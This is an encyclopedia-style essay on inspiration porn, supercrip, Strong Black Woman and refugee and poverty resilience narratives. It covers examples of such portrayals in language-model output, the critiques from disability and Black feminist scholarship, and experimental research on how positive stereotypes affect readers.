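# Inspiration and resilience narratives about disabled and marginalized people in AI-generated text

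## What inspiration and resilience narratives are

Inspiration and resilience narratives are portrayals of disabled or marginalized people that make courage, strength or endurance the main fact about them. Journalism, film and charity appeals have long used them, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for first-person descriptions of imagined people. In one, a Black woman looks in a mirror and says, "My deep brown eyes sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience." She describes her hair as a crown from "generations of strong Black women". In another, a white man looking in a mirror describes pale skin that reddens when he forgets his sunscreen. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write a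 social media post as a person with autism. The post included the sentence "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents".

Newer models have since replaced both. Nothing in either passage is unkind, so software that screens for abuse lets both through. Many disabled people, Black women and scholars object to such passages anyway, while some readers welcome them. The evidence on how models write about these groups is fullest for disability, good at the level of single words for Black women, and thin for refugees and poor people.

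### The narratives

Inspiration porn is a portrayal that holds disabled people up as inspiring because they are disabled, for the benefit of a non-disabled audience. The Australian activist Stella Young made the phrase famous. A typical example is a photograph of a disabled child running or drawing, with a caption such as "Your excuse is invalid". "Porn" is used here as it is in "real estate porn". The philosophers C. Thi Nguyen and Bekka Williams define porn in this loose sense as a representation people engage with mainly for a gratifying reaction, free of the usual burdens of dealing with the thing itself. A viewer can feel uplifted by the photograph without having to know the child or help make the child's school accessible, much as someone can enjoy pictures of houses without taking on a mortgage.

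An overcoming narrative is a story that treats disability or hardship as an obstacle the person defeats through attitude or effort. Bombieri and colleagues describe these narratives in generated posts as usually moving from challenge to growth to acceptance. In *Decoding Implicit Bias*, a teaching handout on disability myths, Anglesey (2020) groups overcoming with compensation, under the myth that disabled people are good or productive only if they overcome their disability or make up for it with special abilities. The autism post is an example of compensation because it presents talent as making up for autism.

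Disability scholars call the hero of such stories a supercrip, meaning a disabled character admired for extraordinary feats, or for ordinary acts treated as extraordinary. The "Superhumans" campaigns for the Paralympics in Britain are an example of the first kind. *“Smashing through barriers”?* (Fawcett-Jones, Putland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second, in which Canadian newspapers praised workers with hearing loss for finding ways to do their jobs and cast some of them as heroes.

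The supercrip and inspiration porn overlap considerably. Sami Schalk (2021), in *Black Disability Gone Viral*, finds two differences. Inspiration porn often includes a non-disabled helper, and people mostly use the term for images, videos and stories that circulate online, whereas "supercrip" usually refers to news stories and fiction. Schalk also treats both as ways of framing a person rather than kinds of person, which is more useful for judging generated text. For example, in 2018 a video of ten-year-old Michael Mack Jr. receiving a prosthetic leg with a *Black Panther* design went viral. Black media outlets presented a delighted Black boy and hardly mentioned disability. Local television stations then covered the same video as a story about a disabled child receiving charity.

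The Strong Black Woman is the stereotype of Black women as endlessly strong, self-sacrificing and able to bear any hardship. Erving, Frazier and Davidson-Turner (2024), in *Are characteristics associated with strong Black womanhood linked to depression*, draw on a framework called the superwoman schema, which breaks the idea into five parts:

- an obligation to look strong,
- an obligation to suppress emotion,
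- resistance to being vulnerable,
- a drive to succeed on limited resources,
- an obligation to help others at one's own expense.

Unlike the supercrip, the strong Black woman is also an ideal for many of the people it describes. *The Impact of Structural Determinants on Pregnancy Intention and Reproductive Decision-Making*, a study with African American women, calls it a long-held cultural strength and ties its expectations of extraordinary resilience to the legacy of enslavement. Erving and colleagues note that some researchers see independence and perseverance as resources that have helped older Black women cope. So "strong Black woman" can be a compliment that Black women give one another, and readers cannot tell from a model's output which use of the phrase it reflects.

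"Resilience narrative" is the broadest of these terms. It refers to a portrayal that makes endurance of suffering the main fact about a person or group and leaves the causes of the suffering in the background. The Strong Black Woman is often an example. Others are the refugee who has lost everything and still smiles, and the poor family with nothing but its dignity. Cheng and colleagues connect the language of resilience in generated personas to a broader habit, in recent decades, of offering resilience as a solution to poverty and inequality. But researchers have barely examined what models write about refugees or poor communities. The narrative is familiar from human writing about those groups, so it is reasonable to suspect that models reproduce it, but researchers have not yet shown that they do.

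### What they have in common

In all of these narratives, a person's good qualities come from the group they belong to. The woman at the mirror is strong because she is a Black woman and the women before her were strong, though she has not done anything herself. The autistic writer's talents likewise come from autism, where another person's might come from practice or luck.

Strength implies something to withstand, but nothing in the persona indicates what those generations of women withstood or who imposed it. The autism post is a milder case of the same omission. In the passage that Bombieri and colleagues print, the difficulties are loud noise, certain textures, bright lights and finding company tiring. The post does mention autistic rights and ends with a call for "a more inclusive and understanding world", but the passage doesn't identify any school, employer or shop as a place where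 autistic people are excluded.

The reader comes away uplifted, whether grateful, motivated, or just reassured that things turn out well. Uplifting the reader is the whole purpose of inspiration porn, but only a mild after-effect of the persona at the mirror.

Two models of disability help explain why these narratives leave out the cause of the hardship. The medical model treats disability as a deficit in a person's body or mind that medicine should correct. The social model holds that disability arises when a person's impairment meets barriers that society has built or failed to remove, such as steps, uncaptioned video or an employer's assumptions. In her 2014 talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*, Young illustrated the social model by saying that no amount of smiling at a staircase has ever turned it into a ramp. She argued that society disables people more than their bodies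 and diagnoses do, which does not mean that impairment is painless.

The medical model locates disability in the person, so stories that follow it are naturally about that person overcoming disability. *Informing Future Paralympic Media Approaches* links this model to the supercrip story in sports coverage, which presents disability as an individual problem on the way to success. The social model locates the problem in barriers such as stairs, so the same story would also have to include the people who installed them and those who could pay for a ramp.

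### Deserved praise, pity and insult

Disabled people, Black women and refugees can still be brave, and a writer can still use the word. In a blog post for Disability Rights UK, *Why is inspiration porn entrenched in our attitudes towards disability?*, Kelly distinguishes praise for something courageous, or for a physical challenge that took hard work and discipline, from praise for going to the shop. RespectAbility (2023), an American disability organization, similarly suggests asking whether something would be inspiring if a non-disabled person did it.

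The test works well for the shopping trip, which looks remarkable only because the onlooker has low expectations. It works less well for a case from Overland (2014), an Australian magazine. A support worker there accepts Young's argument that doing one's best in one's own body is not bravery, but still insists on calling some people brave, including those who want to leave the house in a wheelchair that causes excruciating pain. Leaving the house is ordinary for most people, but it is very hard for these people, and the support worker can say why. That seems a better way to distinguish accurate reports of bravery from inspiration and resilience narratives. An accurate report names an act and what made it hard, and would still make sense if the reader did not know which group the person belonged to, while the narratives express admiration but leave the act vague.

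They also differ from open hostility, which uses slurs or describes people as a burden. They are closer to pity. *Self-worth and life meaning*, a study of how people with disabilities perceive media stories, uses the term "pity/heroism dichotomy" for coverage that presents a disabled person as either a victim or a superhero. Fawcett-Jones and colleagues argue that the heroic portrayal, though it looks like the opposite of prejudice, depends on the same low expectations, since only someone who assumes that deaf people cannot manage a job will marvel when one does. That assumption is a form of ableism, or prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, which includes treating non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm.

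### Positive stereotypes and representational harm

A positive stereotype is a flattering trait attributed to people because of the group they belong to. Cheng and colleagues define stereotypes as traits broadly associated with a group in ways that reinforce existing social hierarchies, which doesn't require the trait to be an insult. They also distinguish marked groups, such as Black women, whose identity writers usually name, from unmarked groups, usually white men, which writers treat as the default. The two mirrors at the start of this section show the difference, since the woman's features stand for her people and its history, while the man's skin burns but doesn't stand for anything.

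Representational harm is harm caused by how a group is portrayed, rather than by denying its members a job, loan or service. A blind applicant whom a hiring program rejects for being blind has lost a job. If a thousand generated biographies describe blind people as inspiring, no particular person has an identifiable loss, and any harm lies in what readers come to expect of blind people and what blind people come to expect of themselves. That is harder to demonstrate, and reactions differ between individuals. Bombieri and colleagues, who criticize the pattern, grant that one disabled person might appreciate being a model of resilience while another might find it disrespectful to the pain involved.

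### How a language model comes to write this way

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Any pattern in that text can help the model predict, including the conventions of uplifting human-interest stories. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as they want. Researchers who study portrayals often give the finished model a persona prompt, which asks it to describe or speak as an imagined person. One example is "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompt specifies an identity and almost nothing else, so the model fills in the rest from what it associates with that identity.

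Flattery passes these checks easily. A toxicity classifier is software that scores text for insults, hate and similar content, typically after training on examples that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. "Strength and resilience" looks nothing like the abusive examples, so it gets a low score. The classifier is working as designed, since it measures hostility. Human raters may have overlooked flattery too. Cheng and colleagues found that the criterion closest to stereotyping in a rating rubric OpenAI published in 2022 was "Denigrates a protected class", which praise does not do.

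Bombieri and colleagues think post-training probably causes the positive tone, because it teaches models to avoid anything a rater might find offensive or negative. This is plausible, but neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested it. Developers disclose little about their safeguards, and the models Cheng's team queried were not the ones the rubric was written for.

### One teacher, two profiles

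Young, who once trained as a teacher, had been explaining defamation law to a Melbourne class for twenty minutes when a boy asked when she was going to start her speech. He expected a motivational speech because, in his experience, people in wheelchairs came to school to give one. The two profiles below are invented and describe the same geography teacher. The first resembles the kind of speech the boy expected.

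> Despite being confined to a wheelchair, Joan Petrie has never let anything stand in her way. Every morning she greets her geography students with a radiant smile, living proof that our only limits are the ones we set ourselves. Her journey has not been easy, but it has given her a compassion no textbook could teach. Ten minutes in her classroom will put your own troubles in perspective.

> Joan Petrie has taught geography at Northfield High for eleven years. She rebuilt the Year 10 course around the town's flood maps, and last spring her students took their findings to the council. Petrie, who uses a wheelchair, teaches in a borrowed room on the ground floor because the lift broke in September and the school has twice put off repairing it. She marks hard and says she runs the chess club badly.

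In the first profile, "Despite being confined to a wheelchair" presents the chair as the obstacle before Petrie has done anything. "Our only limits are the ones we set ourselves" denies every other obstacle, including the lift. "It has given her a compassion" makes disability the source of her virtue, and the last sentence makes the reader the one who benefits. Without the wheelchair, there would be little left in the profile except that Petrie is a teacher who smiles.

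The second profile also mentions the wheelchair, in the clause "who uses a wheelchair", because the problem with the lift would make no sense without it. The clause "the school has twice put off repairing it" attributes the hardship to the school. The profile praises the flood maps, and the praise would be the same if Petrie did not use a wheelchair. A toxicity classifier should pass both versions. A program that counts positive and negative words might well score the first higher, since the second mentions a broken lift and a badly run chess club.

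## The case against these narratives in disability, race and media studies

A reader could object to the first profile of Joan Petrie for any of four reasons. It uses Petrie's life to make readers feel better about their own. It treats a teacher greeting a class as remarkable. It offers a lesson about mindset instead of addressing the broken lift. And its description of Petrie's radiant smile makes wheelchair users who are tired, or furious about the lift, look bad by comparison.

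Critics often make all four objections at once, although they apply to different texts. Some can apply to a single photo caption, while others apply only to thousands of stories taken together. The objections also differ in whether a critic needs to know what the author meant, how the audience uses the text, or what happens afterwards to the people in it.

### Other people's lives as a tonic

Young made the case in July 2012 in "We're Not Here for Your Inspiration", an article for Ramp Up, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's disability website. Young criticized captioned photographs of disabled children that were then spreading on social media, writing that the pictures exist so that non-disabled people can put their own worries into perspective. This works only if viewers assume that the smiling child has a terrible life and needs special courage to live it.

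Young made the best-known version of the argument in a TEDxSydney talk in April 2014, saying that such images "objectify one group of people for the benefit of another group". The viewer thinks that things could be worse, that "I could be that person". Young then asked what the image offers someone who already is that person. Disability Visibility Project's *Stella Young Inspiration Porn and the Objectification of Disabled People* (2014), a post from an online community for disabled people's stories, recommended the talk and said that inspiration porn was nothing new to people with disabilities.

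The objection applies even when people mean well, and Young accepted that those who call her an inspiration "mean it as a compliment". It depends much more on the audience. Nguyen and Williams define porn, in the loose sense, by how people use a representation, so the same picture can be porn in one setting and not in another. A photograph of a girl drawing with a pencil in her mouth is a family photograph in her grandmother's hallway, but it becomes inspiration porn when strangers share it to feel uplifted. A caption such as "Your excuse is invalid" removes most of the doubt because it could only be meant for a stranger with excuses. A photograph with such a caption can therefore be objectionable by itself, which usually isn't true of the photograph alone.

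One reply is that everyone uses other people's lives for inspiration, and that readers of polar explorers' diaries do the explorers no wrong. Young agreed that inspiration can be fine, and gave two examples of learning from other disabled people: picking up dropped things with barbecue tongs, and charging a phone from a wheelchair battery. Young rejected the lesson that one is luckier than they are. The objection therefore covers only inspiration that draws comfort from someone's supposed misfortune.

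This objection is also weaker when disabled people choose to tell inspiring stories about themselves. The child in the photograph probably had no say in the caption, whereas a motivational speaker decides what to say and what to keep private, and may earn a living from the talk. The audience might still go home thinking "at least I'm not him", but nobody has used the speaker without permission. Any problem with the talk is more likely to be its content, such as a claim that attitude is all anyone needs.

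When a language model invents an inspiring blind biologist, there is no real person whose permission is needed. The complaint has to be that blind people as a group are repeatedly used to inspire others, and one invented biologist is little evidence of that.

Some scholars also question the term "inspiration porn." In *Pornographication*, Thorneycroft draws on pornography research to ask what is at stake when people attach "porn" to material that isn't pornographic. Young chose the word deliberately because she saw these narratives as objectifying disabled people, but her argument that they use people doesn't depend on it.

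### Praise for very little

In the talk, Young said that when she was fifteen, someone from her town wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award. Her parents pointed out that she hadn't achieved anything, and Young agreed. She got good marks, had an undemanding job in her mother's hairdressing salon and watched a lot of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, so the only reason to nominate her was her disability.

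Silva and Howe (2012), in *The (In)validity of Supercrip Representation of Paralympian Athletes*, make the same argument about sport. They examine two publicity campaigns, Portugal's "Super Athlete" project for the Paralympics of 2000 to 2008 and the British broadcaster Channel 4's "Freaks of Nature" campaign for 2012. They open with a line from a book about the Paralympics: "The Olympics is where heroes are made. The Paralympics is where heroes come." On this view, Paralympians, unlike Olympians, are heroes before they win anything. Silva and Howe trace such praise to low expectations, as Fawcett-Jones and colleagues do for newspapers, and add that the praise helps keep those expectations low.

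Of the four objections, this one works best for criticizing a single text, because a critic doesn't need to know what the author intended or measure any effect on readers. The critic only has to ask what someone would have to believe to find the act remarkable. Autostraddle, an online magazine, has a variant of RespectAbility's test, in which the reader takes the disability out of the story and looks at what achievement is left. For Young at fifteen, that was a part-time job.

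But the test can only be applied to a specific act, and it requires some knowledge of how hard that act was. Silva and Howe concede that experiences of disability vary too much to allow a standard measure of the extraordinary. They also acknowledge that honest appreciation can be very difficult to tell from a stereotype, and that the difference depends partly on context and on how widely the story circulates. Elite sport is the clearest case for honest appreciation. In Kelly's article, a man who works with the Paralympics says that people often call Paralympians inspirational and that in a lot of cases "it is perfectly true".

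Low expectations can also produce too little praise. In *Extraordinary Normalcy, Ableist Rehabilitation, and Sporting Ablenationalism* (2020), Pullen, Jackson and colleagues analysed about 90 hours of Channel 4's coverage of the 2016 Paralympics, including 50 short films about athletes' lives. The rider Sophie Christiansen, who has severe cerebral palsy, had won several gold medals in dressage but was among the least visible athletes in the broadcasts. Her film showed a coach beside the horse calling encouragement, while she talked about balancing sport with education and having fun. Pullen and colleagues thought the film made one of the best riders in her sport look like an amateur.

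That film left out some superlatives that Christiansen deserved, so removing words like "heroic" and "inspiring" would not have improved it. Silva and Howe describe the underlying fault as a tendency to overvalue or undervalue achievement whenever disability is present. Their description is more useful than a rule against praise.

### Barriers as a matter of attitude

Young particularly disliked the caption "The only disability in life is a bad attitude". In the 2012 article she called it victim blaming because it makes disabled people responsible for their own exclusion. In 2014 she added to the remark about smiling at stairs, saying that a smile will not put captions on a television programme and that standing in a bookshop with a positive attitude will not turn the books into braille.

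The caption is false, so a critic can reject it without considering other texts or its author's intentions. Most overcoming narratives are harder to fault because they never state the claim. They follow one determined person and leave out the people who could have removed the obstacle. Silva and Howe observe that writers use the verb "overcome" almost entirely in the first person. Overcoming is lonely work that changes the disabled person a good deal and rarely requires the majority to change. Pullen and colleagues list this reliance on individual effort among the assumptions behind the supercrip, along with low expectations and the belief that impairment is always bad.

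A single story can't be faulted much for what it omits, because every short profile leaves out most of a person's life. An article about a swimmer's race doesn't have to describe the changing rooms. The criticism is stronger when the writer dwells on hardship without giving a cause, as in the first Petrie profile. It is stronger still when nearly every story about disabled people omits the same thing, because readers then have nowhere else to learn about it.

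In *The Problem with Inspiration Porn*, the Norwegian disability scholar Jan Grue (2016) offers a provisional critique of inspiration porn and makes overcoming part of a tentative definition. Under this definition, inspiration porn represents disability as "a desirable but undesired characteristic", usually by showing one person with a visible or symbolic bodily deficit that the person can and must overcome through physical prowess. The phrase fits the viewer of the running child, who admires what disability seems to have brought out in the child but would hate to be disabled.

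This definition is narrower than Young's. It fits athletes and children on running blades, but Petrie and the autistic writer with "unique perspectives and talents" perform no physical feat. The word "usually" allows for some exceptions. Young's question about who benefits is easier to apply to generated text, which often praises inner qualities and describes no action.

Grue also noticed, awkwardly for the critics, that inspiration porn resembles the disability movement's own language of empowerment and affirmation, even though it seems at first to belong with the medical model of disability. Activists have spent decades telling disabled people that they are capable and have nothing to be ashamed of, so a poster that says "I can do anything" could come from a disability rights march or a gym.

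One way to tell overcoming narratives from other praise of disabled people's strength is to ask what the strength is needed for. In her talk, Young praised disabled people's "strength and endurance", which overcoming narratives also praise, but she located the difficulty in a world that treats disabled people as exceptions and objects rather than in their own bodies.

### A standard that others fail

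Jess Norwell, a wheelchair user with several chronic conditions, told the magazine Huck that she felt "immense guilt" for not engaging more with the Paralympics. She said the Games ought to be a celebration for disabled people but sometimes seemed more like a display of "acceptable disabled people" for others to enjoy. The article, *Do the Paralympics enforce harmful narratives about disabled…*, argues that the idea that determination can defeat disability implies that people who remain disabled haven't tried very hard.

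Research on the Paralympics reviewed by Pullen and colleagues suggests that audiences rank disabled athletes, more readily accepting those whose bodies look and work more like non-disabled ones. Successful athletes may measure themselves against this non-disabled ideal too. For *Marketing the Acceptably Athletic Image* (2003), Hardin asked wheelchair athletes about sport advertising. They said they mostly ignored it because it had little to do with their lives, but they were acutely sensitive to positive images of disability. Hardin concluded that even those who had begun to reject their oppression still held an able-bodied ideal.

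A single true story about a swimmer does not set a standard for Norwell. If she feels judged, it is because such stories are so common and other stories about disabled people are so rare. The objection therefore holds only if there is a pattern of such stories and it leads other people to think less of Norwell, or leads her to think less of herself. The guilt expressed in one interview shows that this can happen, but surveys and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

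Athletes have a good reply, which is that the supercrip narrative attracts an audience and makes disability sport more visible. Pullen and colleagues report that athletes tended to see the narrative as positive for this reason in the few studies that asked them. This is compatible with Norwell's guilt, because athletes may get attention and sponsors from a story that makes life slightly worse for disabled people who will never compete. Critics who speak for "disabled people" in general have to decide whose interests count for more, and few explain how they decided.

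### Schalk's reassessment of the supercrip

By the mid-2010s, scholars were applying "supercrip" to Paralympic champions, fictional heroes and disabled people who held jobs. Schalk objected to this broad use in *Reevaluating the Supercrip* (2016), which treats "supercrip" as a collection of narrative types rather than a single stereotype. Storytellers produce these types by different means, depending on medium and genre. Schalk wanted critics to be able to explain why people enjoy these stories as well as why they are objectionable. Critics who follow this advice have to identify what makes a story objectionable, such as a superlative for an ordinary act, because the label alone doesn't explain it.

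Schalk applies the advice in a later study of the video of Michael Mack Jr. and his *Black Panther* leg, which seven Black media outlets covered between June 4 and June 12, 2018. Schalk argues that the coverage was not inspiration porn, although some headlines promised that the boy's reaction would "make your day" or "melt your whole heart". Several of the articles used the phrase "Black boy joy", which celebrates a childhood that racism often denies to Black boys, and their readers were sharing Mack's delight rather than feeling thankful for their own legs.

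Four local television segments followed in mid-June. Most explained how Mack had lost his leg, and reporters praised him for not letting the amputation hold him back. When a reporter asked Mack about his disability, he said, "It hasn't been a challenge at all." His mother said it had been a challenge for her, and he cheerfully agreed. The headlines presented the artwork as a surprise or a gift from the tattoo artist, although Mack's account suggests that he and his mother commissioned it and probably paid for it.

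Both waves covered the same viral video, so the video alone can't explain the difference between them, although the television segments also drew on new interviews. This supports treating inspiration porn as a way of framing people. The evidence about audiences is weaker. Schalk studied the language of the coverage but not readers' comments, so the claim about what Black readers felt is an interpretation of a single viral story, though a well-informed one.

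Schalk also criticizes the first wave, in which none of the seven articles used the word "disabled" or "amputee". She thinks this omission may suggest that disability is shameful. She connects it to a long history of racists describing all Black people as inherently disabled, which gave Black communities a reason to avoid the word. She concludes that "inspiration porn", a concept scholars built largely on white examples, may not be very useful for analyzing Black media's portrayals of disabled people.

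Too much attention to disability also causes problems. Schalk thinks inspiration porn works best when disability obscures race and everything else about a person. Similarly, Brylla (2019) argues in *Bypassing the Supercrip Trope in Documentary Representations of Blind Visual Artists* that films about blind painters and photographers show sighted audiences how remarkable it is to make pictures without sight, but tell them little about the artist's character.

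Schalk discusses a counterargument from the activist Vilissa Thompson. White disabled critics had objected to coverage of Anaya Ellick, a Black disabled girl who won a handwriting contest. Thompson, a Black disabled woman, also dislikes inspiration porn but sometimes shares such stories. She says she doesn't have the "luxury" of waiting for better ones, because so much coverage of Black disabled people is about someone hurting or killing them. This is also an argument from the pattern of coverage, but it supports sharing some of these stories, because a story's value, like its harm, depends on what else is in circulation. The handwriting story could be tiresome as the hundredth of its kind about white children but welcome as one of very few about Black children.

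### Strength as a burden on Black women

Black feminist writers object to praise for Black women's strength because, they argue, everyone expects Black women to bear too much. This is almost the reverse of disabled people's objection that others expect too little of them.

Michele Wallace (1979) made an early and influential version of this case in *Black Macho and the Myth of the Superwoman*. The myth portrays Black women as extraordinarily strong, able to tolerate unusual amounts of misery and unpleasant work, and free of the fears and insecurities of other women. A woman like that would not need help or protection. Wallace also argued that the myth fed resentment, because Black men could blame Black women for power the women did not have.

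A 1965 US Department of Labor report by Daniel Patrick Moynihan described Black families as matriarchal and said this held Black Americans back. In *Black Feminist Thought* (1990), the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins describes the matriarch as one of several "controlling images" that make racism, sexism and poverty seem natural. The strength that Moynihan saw as a fault in the matriarch is much the same quality that admirers praise in the superwoman, and both views can leave out the effects of low pay and discrimination.

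Collins also argues that Black men who praise their mothers for devotion and self-sacrifice can unintentionally create another image, the "superstrong Black mother". To remain admired, a mother has to keep putting everyone else first. If Collins is right, the expectation created by their praise does harm even though the men are sincere, know the women they are praising, and may be right about what the women have done.

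Asking "would you say it about someone else?" therefore works poorly here. A writer might well call a white woman strong for raising four children alone. The problem arises when people always mention Black women's strength, and when they treat it as a reason not to ask whether these women are tired, neither of which can be seen from one compliment.

In *Feminism and the Politics of Resilience* (2020), the British cultural theorist Angela McRobbie argues more broadly that magazines and self-help culture tell women to be perfect, then reassure them that imperfection is fine, then offer resilience as the way to bounce back. She says this absorbs some of feminism's criticism but leaves the pressures in place, at a time when governments are cutting the welfare services that might have relieved them. Most of her material comes from British media, and much of it concerns young women. Her work supports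 the suspicion that talk of resilience can replace help, but it is not direct evidence about how people describe Black women.

Even so, many Black women value the ideal. Melissa Harris-Perry (2011), an American political scientist, argues in *Sister Citizen* that Black women created the image of the strong Black woman partly for themselves, to counter older stereotypes of them as servile, promiscuous or angry. The image gives them something to be proud of, but she argues that it also hurts them politically, because a group with a reputation for managing alone finds it harder to make claims on the state.

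A woman who tells her sister "you're a strong Black woman" knows what her sister has been through, and may bring her dinner afterwards. When a chatbot uses the phrase because the prompt contained the words "Black woman", the praise isn't based on any knowledge of the woman as an individual.

### Silent refugees and noble poverty

The anthropologist Liisa Malkki did fieldwork in the mid-1980s among Hutu refugees in Tanzania who had fled mass killings in Burundi in 1972. The refugees had detailed political explanations of what had happened to them. *Speechless Emissaries* (Malkki 1996) describes how aid officials tended to discount these accounts and treat the refugees' wounds as more reliable evidence. Charity photographs similarly showed nameless women and children who could have come from any war, and left experts to speak for them.

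Malkki was writing about images of helplessness, but it seems fair to extend the argument to images of resilience. The refugee who smiles after losing everything is often just as silent as the refugee who weeps, and neither mentions an army, a date or a border policy.

Humanitarian policy later adopted the word "resilience". In 2015 the United Nations and its partners began organizing their response to Syrian displacement under the Regional Refugee and Resilience Plan. In *"Resiliency Humanitarianism"* (2015), Suzan Ilcan and Kim Rygiel argue that camp programmes increasingly ask refugees to become enterprising managers of their own lives, which pushes aside their political claims, including claims against the conditions that keep them in camps. The criticism is strongest where programmes offer "resilience" instead of money or rights. It is much weaker against programmes that get refugees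 work permits, which those in long exile may prefer to another year of rations.

Critics also object to stories about exceptional migrants. In May 2018 Mamoudou Gassama, a Malian migrant without legal papers, climbed the outside of a Paris apartment building and rescued a small child hanging from a balcony. President Emmanuel Macron received him at the Élysée Palace and offered him citizenship. Gassama was plainly brave, and any newspaper should have said so, but people might conclude from many such stories that a migrant has to earn a place by doing something astonishing. Dina Nayeri, who fled Iran as a child, had already made this objection in a 2017 essay, "The Ungrateful Refugee". She complained that even people who support refugees like to list their achievements and contributions, as though refugees had to earn the right to stay.

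This resembles the guilt that Norwell described, but the consequences of failing the standard can be worse. A disabled person who isn't inspiring may feel judged, while an unremarkable refugee could lose protection if officials or voters come to think that only remarkable refugees deserve it. Nayeri argues for this effect in the essay but does not measure it.

Refugees also use stories of endurance for their own purposes. Many of the people Malkki met in a Tanzanian camp valued their refugee status because it showed that their exile was temporary and that they had not given up their claim to Burundi. They understood the hardships of exile as a trial they were going through together. Their endurance was part of a political history, with enemies and a goal. This contradicted the picture of refugees as passive.

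Portrayals of poverty have moved between similar extremes. In a 1981 article for the magazine *New Internationalist*, the aid worker Jørgen Lissner called advertisements with starving African children pornographic because they displayed suffering, which he considered as private as sexuality. People now call such images "poverty porn". Many charities began instead to show poor people smiling, working and in charge of their lives. The media scholar Lilie Chouliaraki argues in *The Ironic Spectator* (2013) that donors who see gratitude and dignity in these appeals can lose sight of the inequality between themselves and the people pictured.

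In *The Fortune at the Bottom of the Pyramid* (2004), the business scholar C. K. Prahalad urged companies to recognize the poor as "resilient and creative entrepreneurs". Aneel Karnani replied in *Romanticizing the Poor* (2009) that this flattering picture harms the poor. He argued that if poor people are seen as natural entrepreneurs who always spend wisely, governments have less reason to protect them from bad products or to provide schools, and small loans seem like a substitute for steady jobs.

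Prahalad was answering people who saw the poor as victims or a burden, and returning to that view would be a mistake. But Karnani's argument doesn't require contempt for anyone. Someone can be resourceful and still need a clinic, and a description goes wrong when it uses their resourcefulness to justify not having one.

### One text or many

None of these critics' arguments depends on malicious intent. The strangers Young describes meant well, and so did the sons in Collins's account. The arguments are therefore easy to apply to language models without settling whether a model can intend anything.

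The number of these texts matters much more than the content of any single one. If a newspaper has published a hundred profiles of blind people and ninety are about courage, each of the ninety may be accurate, and each subject may have been happy with the result. A reader of the whole archive would still get a false impression, because courage takes up a far larger share of the archive than of blind people's lives, which also include dull jobs, faults and everyday skills.

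A critic who argues that a newspaper singles out blind people for stories about courage has to compare how often its profiles of blind and sighted people use that theme. If ninety of a hundred profiles of sighted people are also about courage, the newspaper favors the theme regardless of whether the subject is blind. The comparison also has to account for what the writers were asked for, since a series called "Heroes of the Year" will present all its subjects as heroes.

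Journalists have a reasonable defence against complaints about a pattern. A reporter who wrote one of ninety similar profiles had a true story to tell and did not write the other eighty-nine. It is hard to say why that reporter is at fault or why that profile should change, and responsibility for the pattern is shared among editors and rival newspapers over several decades.

The defence is much weaker for a language model. One company trains the system that produces all the profiles, and it can generate a thousand of them in an afternoon, see what they have in common, and change how often each theme appears by training the system differently. But a user who asks for a biography of a blind biologist sees only one pleasant profile and cannot know that the previous five hundred were also about courage.

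Even for the company, a complaint about proportions is a poor reason to ban a word. Someone may ask a model to help write a eulogy for a mother who raised five children on a cleaner's wages. If her family remembers her as a strong Black woman, the eulogy should say so, preferably along with the hours she worked and what she was paid.

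## Experiments and surveys on how such portrayals affect people

Researchers can test some of the critics' objections. If a story about a contented poor family eases readers' consciences, readers should think society is fairer afterward. If praise for Black people's strength hides their needs, people should expect Black people to suffer less than others from the same injury. Psychologists have run experiments on both ideas, and health researchers have surveyed Black women who hold themselves to the ideal of strength. People, rather than language models, created nearly all the stories and films in these studies.

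### Contented poor people and a fair society

Kay and Jost (2003), in *Complementary Justice*, tested whether people accept inequality more easily when a story gives the poor something that the rich lack. In the first of four experiments, participants who read about people who were poor but happy or rich but miserable scored higher on system justification, the tendency to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, than those who read examples in which money and happiness went together. A second experiment had the same result with characters who were poor but honest or rich but dishonest. In the last two, people who had read examples in which the good trait went with wealth recognized words about justice faster than neutral words, which suggests that those examples had made them think about fairness.

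These comparisons don't show whether the happy poor person reassured readers or the miserable one disturbed them. Ulybina and Antonova (2022), in *Relation of Belief in Justice to the Typicality of Complementary Stereotypes*, could tell these effects apart because a third of their participants read nothing. They adapted the original stories for 260 Russians, half of whom worked for non-profit organizations and half for companies. In their version, Alexander's father runs a factory, privatizes it and sells it at a profit. His classmate Mikhail's father loses his job there, and Mikhail ends up working at a car wash. Some participants read that Mikhail had a loving family and loyal friends while Alexander was lonely, and others read the reverse.

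Among company employees, belief in a just world rose slightly after the story about happy Mikhail, but the rise was too small to rule out chance. Among non-profit employees, it fell after the story about miserable Mikhail. This is weak evidence, with only about 43 people in each group, but it suggests that the unhappy story may unsettle readers more than the happy one soothes them. If so, the main harm of a cheerful story about poverty is that it takes the place of an unhappy one.

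At least one test of the wider theory has failed to support it. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a related 2005 study by Kay, Jost and a colleague. Kakimoto and colleagues repeated that study's method in two Japanese experiments in 2026 and found none of the predicted effects. This doesn't overturn the 2003 result, which came from a different procedure, but it is a reason to run a large replication of the 2003 study too.

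Jost and Kay also tested flattering stereotypes of women in three experiments with 484 people, published in 2005. Women who were reminded that women are warm and caring expressed more support for the status quo than women in control conditions.

### Praise that readers do not question

Toxicity classifiers don't flag flattering stereotypes, and human readers may be lenient with them too. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, gave 52 students a fake newspaper article about a scientific finding. One version reported that Black people did better than white people on a test of athletic ability, and the other that they did worse on a test of intelligence. When asked, 44% of those who read the athletic article said it was biased, compared with 74% of those who read the intelligence article. In a second experiment, with 48 students, the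 intelligence article upset readers, while those who read the athletic article felt much like those who read an article about the seabed.

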